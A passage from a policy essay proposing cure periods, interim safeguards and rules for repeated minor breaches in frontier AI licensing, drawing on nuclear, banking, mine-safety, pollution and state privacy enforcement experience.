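| 2 in 10,000 | 18 days |
| 2 in 100 | 4.4 hours |

The middle row's 18-day cure period would be reckless if the bottom row were correct, because it would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 100 times the limit. But always using the bottom row would give developers only an afternoon for repairs that take weeks.

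Nuclear engineers also work with uncertain estimates, but they are in a much better position than AI regulators. They model the same plant with and without the pump, and according to the NRC template, most errors in the model affect both results similarly. Outside engineers also review the models. AI regulators have no comparable model of how a missing filter leads to an attack.

An interim safeguard avoids the problem. Once the developer turns attachments off, the broken filter adds almost no risk, whichever row of the table is right. The regulator can then base the deadline on how long a competent team would need to make the repair.

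Partial safeguards are less reliable. Suppose the developer keeps attachments on for a few vetted laboratories and this cuts the risk by a factor of 100. The worst case then improves from 4.4 hours to 18 days, but that depends on the factor of 100, which is also a guess. So when the possible harm is severe, the regulator should prefer safeguards that remove the exposure over ones that reduce it.

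A regulator could use interim safeguards to dismantle a product one feature at a time. A statute could guard against this by limiting each restriction to what the breach affected and ending it once the developer proves the repair. If the breach affects everything the model does, as when a developer skips the safety tests altogether, the only adequate safeguard may be to take the model off the market. That is a suspension, and the regulator should have to follow the procedure for one.

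### What 30 or 60 days means as models improve

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, finds that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At that rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow by about 21% in 30 days and 46% in 60, and would triple in the 180 days that the OCC allows itself to propose an enforcement action.

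The notice should cover both the model being tested and any later model that relies on the same control. Most of the growth in capability comes from newer models, so the model under notice does not improve during the cure period. But a developer with 60 days to test that model may have a stronger one ready before the tests are over. If the notice names only the old model, the developer could retire it and release the successor with the same broken filter.

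Attackers can use the newer models too. A server that resisted the hacking tools of early September may not resist those of November, so testers should test a security repair against the best models available when the cure period ends. If the developer's next release is on hold, a 60-day delay puts it roughly half a doubling behind its rivals. This gives the developer a strong reason to finish the repair quickly, but also a reason to hide the next breach.

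METR's figure measures performance on tasks that are largely software work with answers a computer can check, so a 46% rise in 60 days does not mean that a broken filter becomes 46% more dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on where models still lag. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a developer's safety evidence is convincing seems closer to those tasks than to coding.

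Even on software, equal percentage increases in time horizon represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) updated its task set, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over 60 days, the time horizon would grow by 46% on the first estimate and 60% on the second.

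METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

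Work inside companies may also differ considerably from benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from companies' own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

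For these reasons, 3.6 months is a bad number to use in a formula for cure periods. It is still a reason to check progress every week or two during a long cure period, and to review the notice whenever the developer finishes training a new model.

### Deadlines and extensions at the OCC

Bank regulators give companies far longer than a frontier AI regulator could. These are the OCC's main time limits for corrections:

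| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The bank commits to corrective actions for an MRA | 30 days from the written notice, if it did not do so during the examination |
| Examiners review progress on an MRA | Normally every quarter |
| The OCC decides whether to accept a correction plan that an enforcement action requires | Generally 30 days from submission |
| Examiners first assess compliance with an enforcement action | Within 90 days of accepting the plan, or within 120 days of the signing if there is no plan |

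The 30 days in the first row are the time allowed for promising a repair. The manual sets no standard time for completing it, and tells examiners to balance urgency against the benefits of careful planning. Under an enforcement action, a bank that took 30 days to write its plan and waited another 30 for an answer might not face a first assessment until day 150. By then, an AI developer might have replaced the model in question.

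One of the OCC's longer timetables is a better model because it allows restrictions during the cure period. A national bank that owns certain financial subsidiaries must stay well capitalized and well managed. If it does not, it has 45 days from the OCC's notice to sign an agreement that can limit its activities, and 180 days from the notice to correct the problem. After that, the OCC may require it to give up control of the subsidiaries.

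A bank that needs more time to correct a matter requiring attention (MRA) must ask in writing before the deadline. The official who grants the extension must record the reasons, including the risk of the delay. An AI regulator could copy this rule and add a check that the interim safeguards still work. Giving the developer another two weeks poses little risk to the public if attachments are off, but needs a much stronger justification if they are on.

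### Proving that the correction works

An MRA stays open until examiners have validated the correction. If they find that it does not work, the MRA becomes past due, even if the bank finished on time. A bank therefore gains nothing by meeting the deadline with a policy document that does not fix the problem.

Bank examiners must rely heavily on a bank's internal auditors if those auditors have a satisfactory rating and have already checked the correction. A new AI regulator will not have rated any licensee's auditors, so it should test the correction itself or send independent testers, much as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards on Fable 5.

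The notice should specify how much testing is enough. Suppose the repaired filter may miss no more than 1% of prohibited requests. A filter that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of stopping all of 300 independent attempts (0.99^300), so stopping all 300 is fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. However, this is evidence only about attacks like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

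The OCC requires examiners to close an MRA once they have validated the correction, without waiting to see whether it lasts, and to act again if the problem returns. This protects banks from open-ended supervision. But AI developers update their products frequently, and an update caused the fault in the attachment filter. A regulator could therefore close the notice on time but require the developer to repeat the test after every update for the next six months.

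The OCC ends an enforcement action once the bank is in substantial compliance, meaning it has met the essential requirements even if minor, isolated ones remain. Under the same standard, if the attachment filter works and the update process now tests it, an unrevised page in the staff manual should not keep attachments disabled.

Security repairs need more care. In the earlier example of 40 former contractors who could still copy a model's weights, closing 39 accounts would complete 97.5% of the work but leave one contractor able to copy all the weights. The notice should therefore state in advance which requirements are essential, so that nobody measures compliance by the share of tasks completed.

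The regulator should also have a deadline for deciding, about five working days after it receives complete proof. The OCC's manuals set no deadline for validation, but a bank with an open MRA can usually carry on with its business, while a developer with part of its product switched off loses customers every day it waits for the testers.

### Suggested ranges

The ranges below are judgments and do not come from a risk calculation or an existing AI law. The time for interim safeguards runs from the developer's discovery of the breach or from the notice, whichever comes first. The time for correction runs from the notice.

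| Type of breach | Interim safeguard | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| A routine report is late or incomplete | None | 5 to 10 working days |
| A missing report could change a safety decision | Hold any release that depends on it, at once | 1 to 3 days |
| The access log has a gap, but a second record covers it | Preserve the second record, within 24 hours | 14 to 30 days |
| One of two overlapping safeguards fails | Check and protect the other, within 24 hours | 7 days |
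| The only safeguard against severe misuse fails | Turn off the affected function, within hours | 14 to 30 days |
| A developer releases a model without a required safety test | Restrict the untested uses, or withdraw the model if that is impossible, within 24 hours | 14 to 30 days |
| Unauthorized people can reach the weights | Close the access and preserve the logs, the same day | 7 days to establish who had access; 30 to 60 days to fix the cause |
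| The security program has a broad weakness | Limit access to the most capable models, within a few days | 14 days for a plan; 60 to 90 days for the work, with a check every two weeks |
| Someone steals the weights, or the developer wrongly publishes them | Contain the damage, at once | No cure period for the loss; up to 30 days to fix the cause |

The seven-day period for a failed backup comes from the reactor example, and nobody knows yet whether it suits AI. The regulator should publish how long the first few dozen repairs take and adjust the ranges to match.

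The longer correction times apply only if the interim safeguard is in place. If a developer can't or won't restrict the affected function, the time in the middle column becomes the deadline, and the regulator should start considering suspension when it runs out.

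## Repeated minor breaches and the move to suspension

Repeated minor breaches can justify suspending a license when they show a problem that the licensee won't solve by correcting them one at a time. The better test for such a problem is whether a competent repair of the earlier breach would have prevented the later one. Counting breaches is easier but less reliable, because the count depends heavily on how closely anyone checks for them.

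### How small breaches become serious

Repeated minor breaches can add up to a serious risk. Suppose each two-hour gap in a developer's access log carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone copies the model's weights undetected. Twenty gaps in a year then carry a chance of about 2% (1 − 0.999^20), which is far too high for a theft that nobody can undo. Twenty late reports, by contrast, are still only a nuisance if none of them contained anything urgent.

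The breaches can also share a cause that is more serious than any of them. A gap in the log, a filter that stops working and an alarm that fails to sound seem unrelated until someone notices that each followed a software update. Under its 1995 enforcement policy, the NRC could treat several level IV violations with one underlying cause as a single level III problem, to direct the licensee's attention to that cause.

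Finally, the licensee may be using its right to cure to avoid complying. Suppose it costs a developer $50,000 a day to have two people approve every copy of the weights, and each notice allows 14 days to comply. A developer that ignores the rule until the last day, complies briefly and then stops again saves $700,000 per notice. If it does this six times in a year, it saves $4.2 million and breaks the rule for at least 84 days, yet the regulator records six cured breaches. The regulator could treat this as a willful breach if it could prove the developer planned it, but that is hard to prove. A simpler remedy is to allow only one penalty-free cure for each cause in any two-year period.

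### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose one developer commits 20 technical breaches in a year, finds 18 through its own monitoring and reports all 18. Another commits 60 but monitors so little that the regulator learns of only six. A rule that restricts any developer with ten recorded breaches would restrict the first developer, which is safer, and give it a reason to monitor less.

More frequent inspections have the same effect. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, and 22 of them dated from November 2021 or later, after a larger team of supervisors had taken over. Scheduled supervision hours had fallen by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew rapidly. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank's controls were already unsuitable when it was a quarter of its final size. The count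 in earlier years was therefore low partly because supervisors were not paying enough attention.

A regulator can adjust for some of this by dividing late reports by the number of reports due, or violations by hours of inspection. Self-reported breaches are harder to handle. If they do not count, a licensee can keep repeating the same breach as long as it reports it each time. A reasonable compromise is to count them when looking for a common cause but reduce any fine.

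### Four definitions of a pattern

US regulators have defined repetition in very different ways:

| Rule | Trigger | Time window | Consequence | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC: repeat MRA | The same or a substantially similar problem returns after the bank fixed it and examiners closed the MRA | Three years from closure | A "repeat" label, with no automatic sanction | A validated correction |
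| NRC, 1995 policy: repetitive violation | The correction of an earlier violation could reasonably have prevented this one | Two years or the last two inspections, whichever is longer | A level IV violation can rise to level III, which makes a fine possible | An effective correction; old violations also drop out of the window |
| Water pollution: significant noncompliance | Too many measurements over the limit, a report more than 45 days late, or one of several other tests | Six months for measurements | The local authority publishes the company's name in an annual list | Staying clear of the tests, so that the name drops off a later list |
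| Mine safety: pattern of violations | A pattern of violations that could contribute significantly and substantially to a hazard | A review at least once a year, then 90 days after a notice | Miners must leave the affected area after any further violation of this kind | An inspection of the whole mine that finds no such violation, or 90 days without a withdrawal order |

Under the OCC definition, a problem is a repeat only if the bank once fixed it, so one that the bank never fixes is merely "past due". Silicon Valley Bank's oldest open finding dated from June 2019, almost four years before the bank failed, and would not have qualified as a repeat. An AI regulator should treat a breach that a licensee never finished correcting as at least as serious as one that was corrected and then recurred.

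The NRC's definition is the most useful of the four because it depends on whether the last correction was good enough. Before raising the grade, the agency considered how often the violation had happened, how similar the causes were, how much time had passed, how significant the violations were and how well the licensee had corrected the earlier ones. In the same 1995 revision, the agency withdrew a table of examples of how sanctions might rise for similar violations, because it wanted to judge each case on its merits. Judging cases individually makes decisions fairer but harder to predict. Under its current policy, the agency may still deny repeated violations the lenient treatment that most level IV violations receive.

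The water-pollution tests, in 40 CFR 403.8, are much more mechanical. They apply mainly to factories that discharge wastewater into public sewers. Suppose a factory may discharge up to 1 milligram of zinc per liter and takes 12 measurements in six months. It is in significant noncompliance if eight of the 12 exceed the limit by any amount (the threshold is 66%), or if four reach 1.2 milligrams per liter (the threshold is 33%). Because the tests use percentages, they do not penalize a factory for measuring more often, although it could lower its percentages by taking extra samples on days when it expects low readings.

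The late-report test works the same way. A report four days late is a violation, but only a delay of more than 45 days is significant. Forty-five days is far too long for most AI reports, but a fixed number would settle many arguments about lateness. The rule makes no such allowance for dishonesty, so failing to report noncompliance accurately is significant the first time.

Only the mine-safety rule leads directly to something like a suspension. Under section 104(e) of the federal Mine Act, officials order miners out of the area a violation affects, while the rest of the mine stays open. Officials had barely used this power by April 2010, when an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. A computer error had kept the mine off a list of potential pattern violators. Operators could also delay a pattern finding by contesting their citations, because only final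 citations counted. A 2013 rule lets officials count citations as soon as inspectors issue them and removes the step of first warning the operator of a potential pattern.

An AI regulator should copy the 2013 approach to contested breaches, at least for temporary restrictions. Otherwise a developer with enough lawyers could keep breaches off its official record for years by contesting them.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

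Federal Reserve supervisors recorded dozens of problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not act in time. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review says that the bank's 31 open supervisory findings were about triple the number at similar banks. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve review also lists the 31 findings individually. Twelve were "matters requiring immediate attention", a more urgent form of MRA, and fifteen had been open for more than a year. Five concerned access to the bank's computer systems, one from June 2020 and four from October 2022. Supervisors applying a common-cause test would have found a pattern in those five. But only seven findings dealt directly with the bank's ability to meet withdrawals and its modeling of interest rates, the weaknesses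 that did most to bring it down.

The deadlines did little to speed up repairs. The bank had 90 days to respond to three urgent findings from May 2022 about its board, risk management and internal auditors. The response had to include an assessment of what else was missing, so the repairs themselves would have come later. Supervisors had found serious gaps in its emergency funding plan in November 2021, and the bank had only partly fixed them when it failed 16 months later.

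No safeguard limited the danger in the meantime. According to the review, supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action with temporary controls, such as limits on the bank's risk-taking or a review by an independent firm.

The bank also fixed some problems only on paper. When it exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk, it changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. When its stress tests showed that it might run short of cash, it changed some of the tests' assumptions too. Supervisors knew about the second change but planned to examine it in a review the following year.

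Why didn't they escalate? The review gives several reasons:

- The new team considered a lower rating in late 2021, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Officials decided to gather more evidence, and the downgrade came in August 2022.
- The bank looked profitable, and its weak controls had not yet caused visible losses.
- Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an informal enforcement action over its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.
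- Several offices had to agree. They spent more than seven months developing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

Each of these reasons is sensible on its own. A supervisor newly assigned to a bank, for example, should hesitate before overturning a colleague's rating. But there was another good reason to wait every month, and nobody had to justify the total delay.

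The cause of this caution is still disputed. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. In September 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the first results of a new review by an outside firm, Starling. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that these results blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the results came from assessing three earlier government reviews, so they are more a new reading of the record than new evidence. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already raised the concern that the new review was meant to shift blame for a failure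 they attributed partly to deregulation.

EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports a second set of results, in which divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and its regional banks was to blame. An AI regulator can learn from this dispute without settling it, by giving one named official the authority to escalate and a deadline for either doing so or explaining in writing why not.

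### The OCC's policy on persistent weaknesses

Eleven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the OCC, which had not supervised it, published a policy for banks that stay in trouble for years. ABA Banking Journal's *Updated OCC manual addresses actions against banks with ‘persistent weaknesses’* (2023) lists the main signs:

- for more than three years, an overall or management rating of 3 or worse on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, or at least three poor assessments of the bank's risk management;
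- failure to complete on time all the corrections that a formal enforcement action requires;
- several enforcement actions signed or still in force during a three-year period.

The OCC could respond by requiring more capital or limiting the bank's growth, activities or dividends. If that failed, it would consider making the bank shrink, sell businesses or leave some markets. The OCC aimed the policy at large and complex banks but said it might apply the policy to any bank.

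The OCC deleted the policy on August 27, 2026. It kept all its legal powers (Forvis Mazars, 2026), so it can still impose any of these measures where the law allows. But banks no longer have a published account of how the OCC will respond to weaknesses that last for years.

There is a decent case for the deletion. A bank can have a poor management rating for three years because of paperwork problems that put nobody at risk, and a written sequence of sanctions might push examiners toward breaking up a bank that only needs a better compliance officer. Under the new enforcement manual, the OCC is supposed to use the least intervention reasonably necessary to fix a problem in a timely way, which is hard to combine with a standard path toward divestiture.

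A bank's managers are more likely to take a growth limit seriously if they can anticipate it. Examiners can also point to a published policy when colleagues want to wait for one more review. Since Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors doing too little seems at least as real a danger as their doing too much.

Even so, a policy like the deleted one would probably not have helped the Federal Reserve at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's overall and management ratings fell to 3 only in August 2022, so the three years would have ended in 2025. The other two signs require an enforcement action, and the Federal Reserve never issued the memorandum it had planned. A trigger based on the regulator's own formal steps does not work when the regulator is slow to take them. For AI, the clock should start when the licensee receives the first notice.

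Three years would also be much too long to wait, because at METR's estimated rate AI time horizons would double ten times in that period. A long window is useful for reviewing old breaches, but the regulator should not have to wait that long before acting.

The OCC and FDIC made a related choice in the joint rule they adopted on the same day. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) notes that, under the final version, a bank's failure to fix an MRA is not by itself an unsafe practice. The best argument for this is that examiners can issue an MRA by private letter, without a hearing, when harm is only reasonably foreseeable. If ignoring the letter were automatically an unsafe practice, the letter would have nearly the force of a public order, and the agencies' stricter test for such an order would have little effect.

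The argument against this approach is that a bank can stall with few consequences when the harm is foreseeable but unlikely. An AI licensing statute that made a missed correction deadline a separate breach could keep the process fair by letting the licensee promptly contest the cure notice before an independent reviewer.

### Twelve months of small breaches

One hypothetical rule counts a developer's technical breaches over 12 months. The third breach brings a fine, the fifth a ban on new deployments, the seventh a partial suspension and the ninth a full one. For the fourth, sixth and eighth, the developer only has to correct the breach.

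Under the second rule, two breaches share a cause if competently correcting the earlier one would have prevented the later one. The second breach from the same cause brings a fine, the third a ban on new deployments that depend on the faulty process, and the fourth a partial suspension. A full suspension follows only if the partial one fails to contain the problem.

Suppose a developer commits ten breaches in a year, timed here to bring out the difference:

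| Date | Breach | Count | Common-cause test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 | A quarterly report is four days late because the only person who could file it was ill | Correction | Correction |
| February 9 | An update stops the access log for two hours; a second record covers the gap | Correction | Correction |
| March 6 | A contractor's background check lapses for two days | Fine | Correction |
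| April 2 | An update turns off a misuse filter for 40 minutes | Correction | Fine |
| April 24 | An incident report lacks a routine appendix, which arrives the next day | No new deployments | Correction |
| June 11 | An update turns off the two-person rule for copying weights for three hours; nobody copies them | Correction | No new deployments that use the same update process |
| July 22 | A staff training record is missing | Partial suspension | Correction |
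| August 19 | An update silences the alarm on large data transfers for 90 minutes | Correction | Partial suspension |
| October 30 | A quarterly report is one day late because two people each thought the other had filed it | Full suspension | Small fine |
| November 17 | An update turns off the misuse filter for two hours | Already suspended | Full suspension |

Under the count, the regulator would shut the company down over a report that was one day late. The regulator would also have no basis for choosing which part of the license to suspend in July. A missing training record has nothing to do with any particular model or use, so the choice would be more or less random.

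The common-cause test makes it clear that the August suspension should apply to updates. The regulator withdraws the developer's permission to update its most capable model unless an independent tester has checked the update first, but customers can still use the model. The developer would struggle to argue that it wasn't warned, because it received notices about its updates in February, April and June and had time to fix the problem after each one. The subject of those notices matters under section 558(c) because courts have rejected suspensions based on old warnings about something else. Under the count rule, the July suspension would rest on notices about other subjects, and the regulator would have to argue that publishing the rule was enough warning.

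The November update is different in kind because a manager knowingly broke the August order, releasing the update without the independent test to meet a launch date. The regulator can no longer assume that the company will obey a narrower limit, which justifies a full suspension. If a junior engineer acting alone had bypassed the test and managers had reported it within the hour, taking that one model offline would probably be enough.

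The count can also be too lenient. If the developer had committed only the five breaches involving updates, the count would have led to a fine in June and a ban on new deployments in November. The developer's updates would have kept turning off safeguards through the autumn.

People can describe a cause as broadly or as narrowly as they like, which makes the common-cause test easy to dispute. The developer will say that the April and June updates used different software, and a hostile regulator will say that all ten breaches came from bad management. The NRC's wording reduces this problem by tying the test to a specific earlier repair. After the February breach, a competent team would have started checking every safety setting after every update, which would have caught the fault in April. The test would not link the access log breach to the contractor's lapsed background check, because no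 reasonable repair of the log would have renewed the check.

The October report is a closer case. In January the developer responded to the late report by naming a second person who could file it, which caused the confusion. A better correction would have made one person responsible for filing, so the two late reports probably share a cause. But a small fine is enough, because neither delay affected anyone's safety.

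A breach count still has one good use, which is to trigger a review. After a fifth breach in 12 months, the statute could require an official from outside the case team to search for a common cause within 30 days and record the result. In the example, the official would start in late April and find that two of the five breaches came from updates. The count would never lead to a sanction by itself, but it would keep the regulator from letting findings pile up, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

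### Lifting the suspension

To end the partial suspension, the developer should have to prove that it has removed the cause, and not just that it has switched the alarm back on. Its three earlier corrections had each restored one control and left the update process alone. The regulator could require four things:

- an explanation of why updates change safety settings, with evidence;
- an automatic check that reverses any update that turns off a required control;
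- a search of past updates for other failures that nobody noticed;
- a run of test updates, watched by an independent tester, in which every control stays on.

The number of clean test updates needed depends on how often the old process failed. Suppose that by August the developer had sent out 40 updates and four of them had turned off a control, a failure rate of 10%. If nothing had changed, the chance that 30 test updates would all be clean would be about 4% (0.9^30), so 30 clean updates are fairly good evidence that the process has improved. The developer could run them on a copy of its systems in a few days. The test updates must be as varied as real ones, because 30 copies of the same harmless update would prove very little.

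The OCC does not let its examiners keep an MRA open to see whether a correction lasts. That is reasonable for a first breach, but a regulator has more reason to wait for evidence after three failed corrections. But it should not wait for a perfect record. The mine-safety rule requires an inspection of the whole mine that finds no serious violations. Similarly, a lapsed background check should not delay the return of a model whose update process now works.

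Lifting the full suspension needs further proof, because the developer ignored an order. The developer should have to show who approved the November update, take that authority away from them, and install a lock that blocks any update the tester hasn't approved. The regulator could then restore the service but keep the August limit on updates until the developer passes the tests. The developer's security staff must be able to keep working throughout the suspension, because the weights need protection even when nobody is using the model.

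Both suspensions should expire after a fixed period unless the regulator renews them on fresh evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would require for emergency orders. Ninety days would be a sensible maximum, but a developer should get its license back as soon as it passes the tests, even if that takes only a week.

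## Whether warnings and cure periods improve compliance

Warnings get many companies to fix the problem named in the warning. There is much less evidence that warnings make companies comply before anyone checks, and an automatic right to cure gives a calculating company a reason to wait for a warning before complying.

### The savings from waiting

Suppose a required safety test costs a developer $2 million a year, and the regulator has a 25% chance each year of noticing if the developer skips it. If the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty for skipping the test is $2.5 million a year, so running the test is cheaper.

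Suppose the law lets every company cure its first breach without penalty. The developer can skip the test until a notice arrives, then start testing before the deadline and pay nothing. Its expected penalty is zero, and raising the fine to $1 billion would not change that. The regulator takes four years on average to notice the breach, and by then the developer has saved $8 million by not testing.

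Real companies have other reasons to comply. Customers may leave after a public notice, and many engineers would insist on running the test anyway. But those reasons exist without any law, and the cure right removes the extra reason the fine was supposed to provide.

### Harrington's two groups

Companies often obey rules that regulators rarely enforce. *Regulatory Dealing* describes this puzzle at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency rarely pursued the violators it found, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies complied much of the time.

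In a model the economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988, the regulator sorts companies into two groups with different inspection rates and fines. A company caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group and can return to the lenient one by complying. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) later tested the model in a laboratory.

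Suppose the lenient group works like the example above, with a 25% chance of detection and no fine. In the strict group, the regulator inspects half the developers each year and fines violators $3 million. The expected fine is $1.5 million a year, which is less than the $2 million cost of the test. But developers in the strict group also have another reason to comply, because an inspection that finds them complying returns them to the lenient group.

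| Developer's strategy | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Always run the test | $2 million |
| Once in the strict group, stay there and never run the test | $1.5 million |
| Run the test only in the strict group | $0.67 million |

The last strategy costs the developer the least. The developer spends an average of four years in the lenient group, paying nothing, then two years in the strict group, paying for the test. The threat of future penalties therefore produces more compliance than the fines alone would, but the developer still skips the test two-thirds of the time.

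To make the developer comply from the start, the regulator has to make being in the strict group costly in itself. If a hold on new releases cost the developer more than $4 million for each year in that group, always running the test would be its cheapest option. The regulator could then waive the fine for a first breach and still deter it.

In the laboratory, people's behavior changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to imperfect calculation. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond 1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold if companies differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. Both conditions apply to AI developers. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might likewise overlook late reports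 from a developer that agrees to better security, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the bargain was worthwhile.

### Limiting the right to self-reported breaches

A cure right can also be limited to breaches that the developer reports before the regulator starts asking about them. In the original example, a developer that skips the test and doesn't report it would again face an expected penalty of $2.5 million, so it does better to run the test. A developer that missed the test by accident can report the mistake and pay nothing.

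A developer could exploit a loophole by skipping the test all year, saving $2 million and reporting the breach in December. The regulator can close most of this loophole by requiring a report within a few days of discovery and excluding willful breaches, though it may struggle to prove when a company first knew.

Another solution is to charge for reported breaches, but less than for hidden ones. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can get people to report their own violations without materially weakening their incentive to comply. For example, it could charge $2.4 million for a reported breach. A developer that had already skipped the test would rather pay that than face an expected penalty of $2.5 million, and a developer deciding whether to skip it would still find it cheaper to run the test. However, an engineer who has to explain a $2.4 million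 bill may be less willing to report. For minor accidental breaches, it seems better to charge nothing.

### What happened at polluting plants

The best evidence on these questions comes from pollution control. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using monthly pollution reports and enforcement records from 1988 to 1996. The mills fell under 23 regulatory jurisdictions, so the study could compare what happened after a regulator issued a fine with what happened when it did not.

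In the year after one additional fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, and the effect on them was still about 27% in the second year. The fines averaged only $48,000, and a 1% larger fine was associated with just 0.11% fewer violations, which suggests that issuing a fine at all mattered more than its size.

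Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mill that received one or on its neighbors. This is the most direct evidence against relying on warnings, but it is not very strong. The data contain only 44 such actions and 24 fines, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Regulators also chose when to issue fines, and some of the improvement that followed may have come from other things they were doing at the time.

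The violation data came from the mills' own reports, so fines might have led managers to hide pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. False reports could also lead to prison sentences. An AI regulator would need a similar check, since a developer's breaches are much harder to measure than waste in a river.

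More inspections do not necessarily improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, which then complied only slightly more than the others.

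The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is a good argument for letting regulators choose which plants to inspect, even though this regulator had poor information about pollution.

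*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides the strongest support for raising penalties for companies with worse compliance records. It studies the EPA's enforcement of air-pollution rules. Repeat or serious offenders can become "high priority violators", who face more inspections and larger fines. The working paper gives the example of a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. It left the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control.

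Blundell and colleagues used about 2.3 million quarterly observations of plants over seven years to model when a plant invests in cleaner equipment. They then simulated a system that treats all violators alike. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To hold damage constant, the agency would have to collect about six times as much in fines.

High priority status was itself a penalty, as it has to be in the Harrington example. In the working paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that it harmed the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps by damaging the plant's reputation. Making fines rise even more steeply would have had little further effect.

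These simulations assume that plants weigh future penalties much as plants in the model do. They support treating a first violation more leniently than a fourth, which gives a plant time to invest before the large fines begin. They do not show that a first violation should go unpunished, because the EPA can fine ordinary violators too.

### Cure rights in California and Connecticut

State privacy laws offer the closest experience with a legal right to cure. California began enforcing its Consumer Privacy Act in July 2020. A business broke the law only if it failed to cure an alleged violation within 30 days of notice. A year later, the attorney general announced that 75% of the businesses that received a notice had come into compliance within that time. The rest were still within the 30 days or under investigation, according to Compliance Week (2021), and the state had not announced any fines.

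JD Supra's *Worth the Wait* points out that the law did not explain how a business could cure a past violation, although changing its future conduct seemed to be enough to close an investigation. A company that had sold customers' data without letting them opt out could add an opt-out link to its website, but this would not recover the data it had already sold.

The first public penalty came in August 2022, when a company paid $1.2 million over allegations that it had illegally sold data. The case grew out of a sweep in which the attorney general's office sent more than 100 notices (Byte Back, 2022). The mandatory cure period expired on January 1, 2023. After that, the state's privacy agency could still grant time to cure but no longer had to, according to Inside Privacy's *California's Office of the Attorney General Posts 13 New CCPA Investigations* (2022).

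Some companies still did not comply. According to the California Office of the Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* page, the mobile game company Jam City agreed in November 2025 to pay $1.4 million over allegations that it gave consumers no way to opt out of the sale of their data. One case cannot show whether compliance improved after the cure right ended, because the state chooses whom to investigate.

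Connecticut's privacy law gave companies 60 days to cure violations, until that right expired at the end of 2024. The law required the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) lists more than a dozen cure notices in the first six months, ten of them about privacy policies, but the office could not say with certainty how many companies had fully cured their violations. Some companies' repairs had not solved the problem, and every case needed further follow-up.

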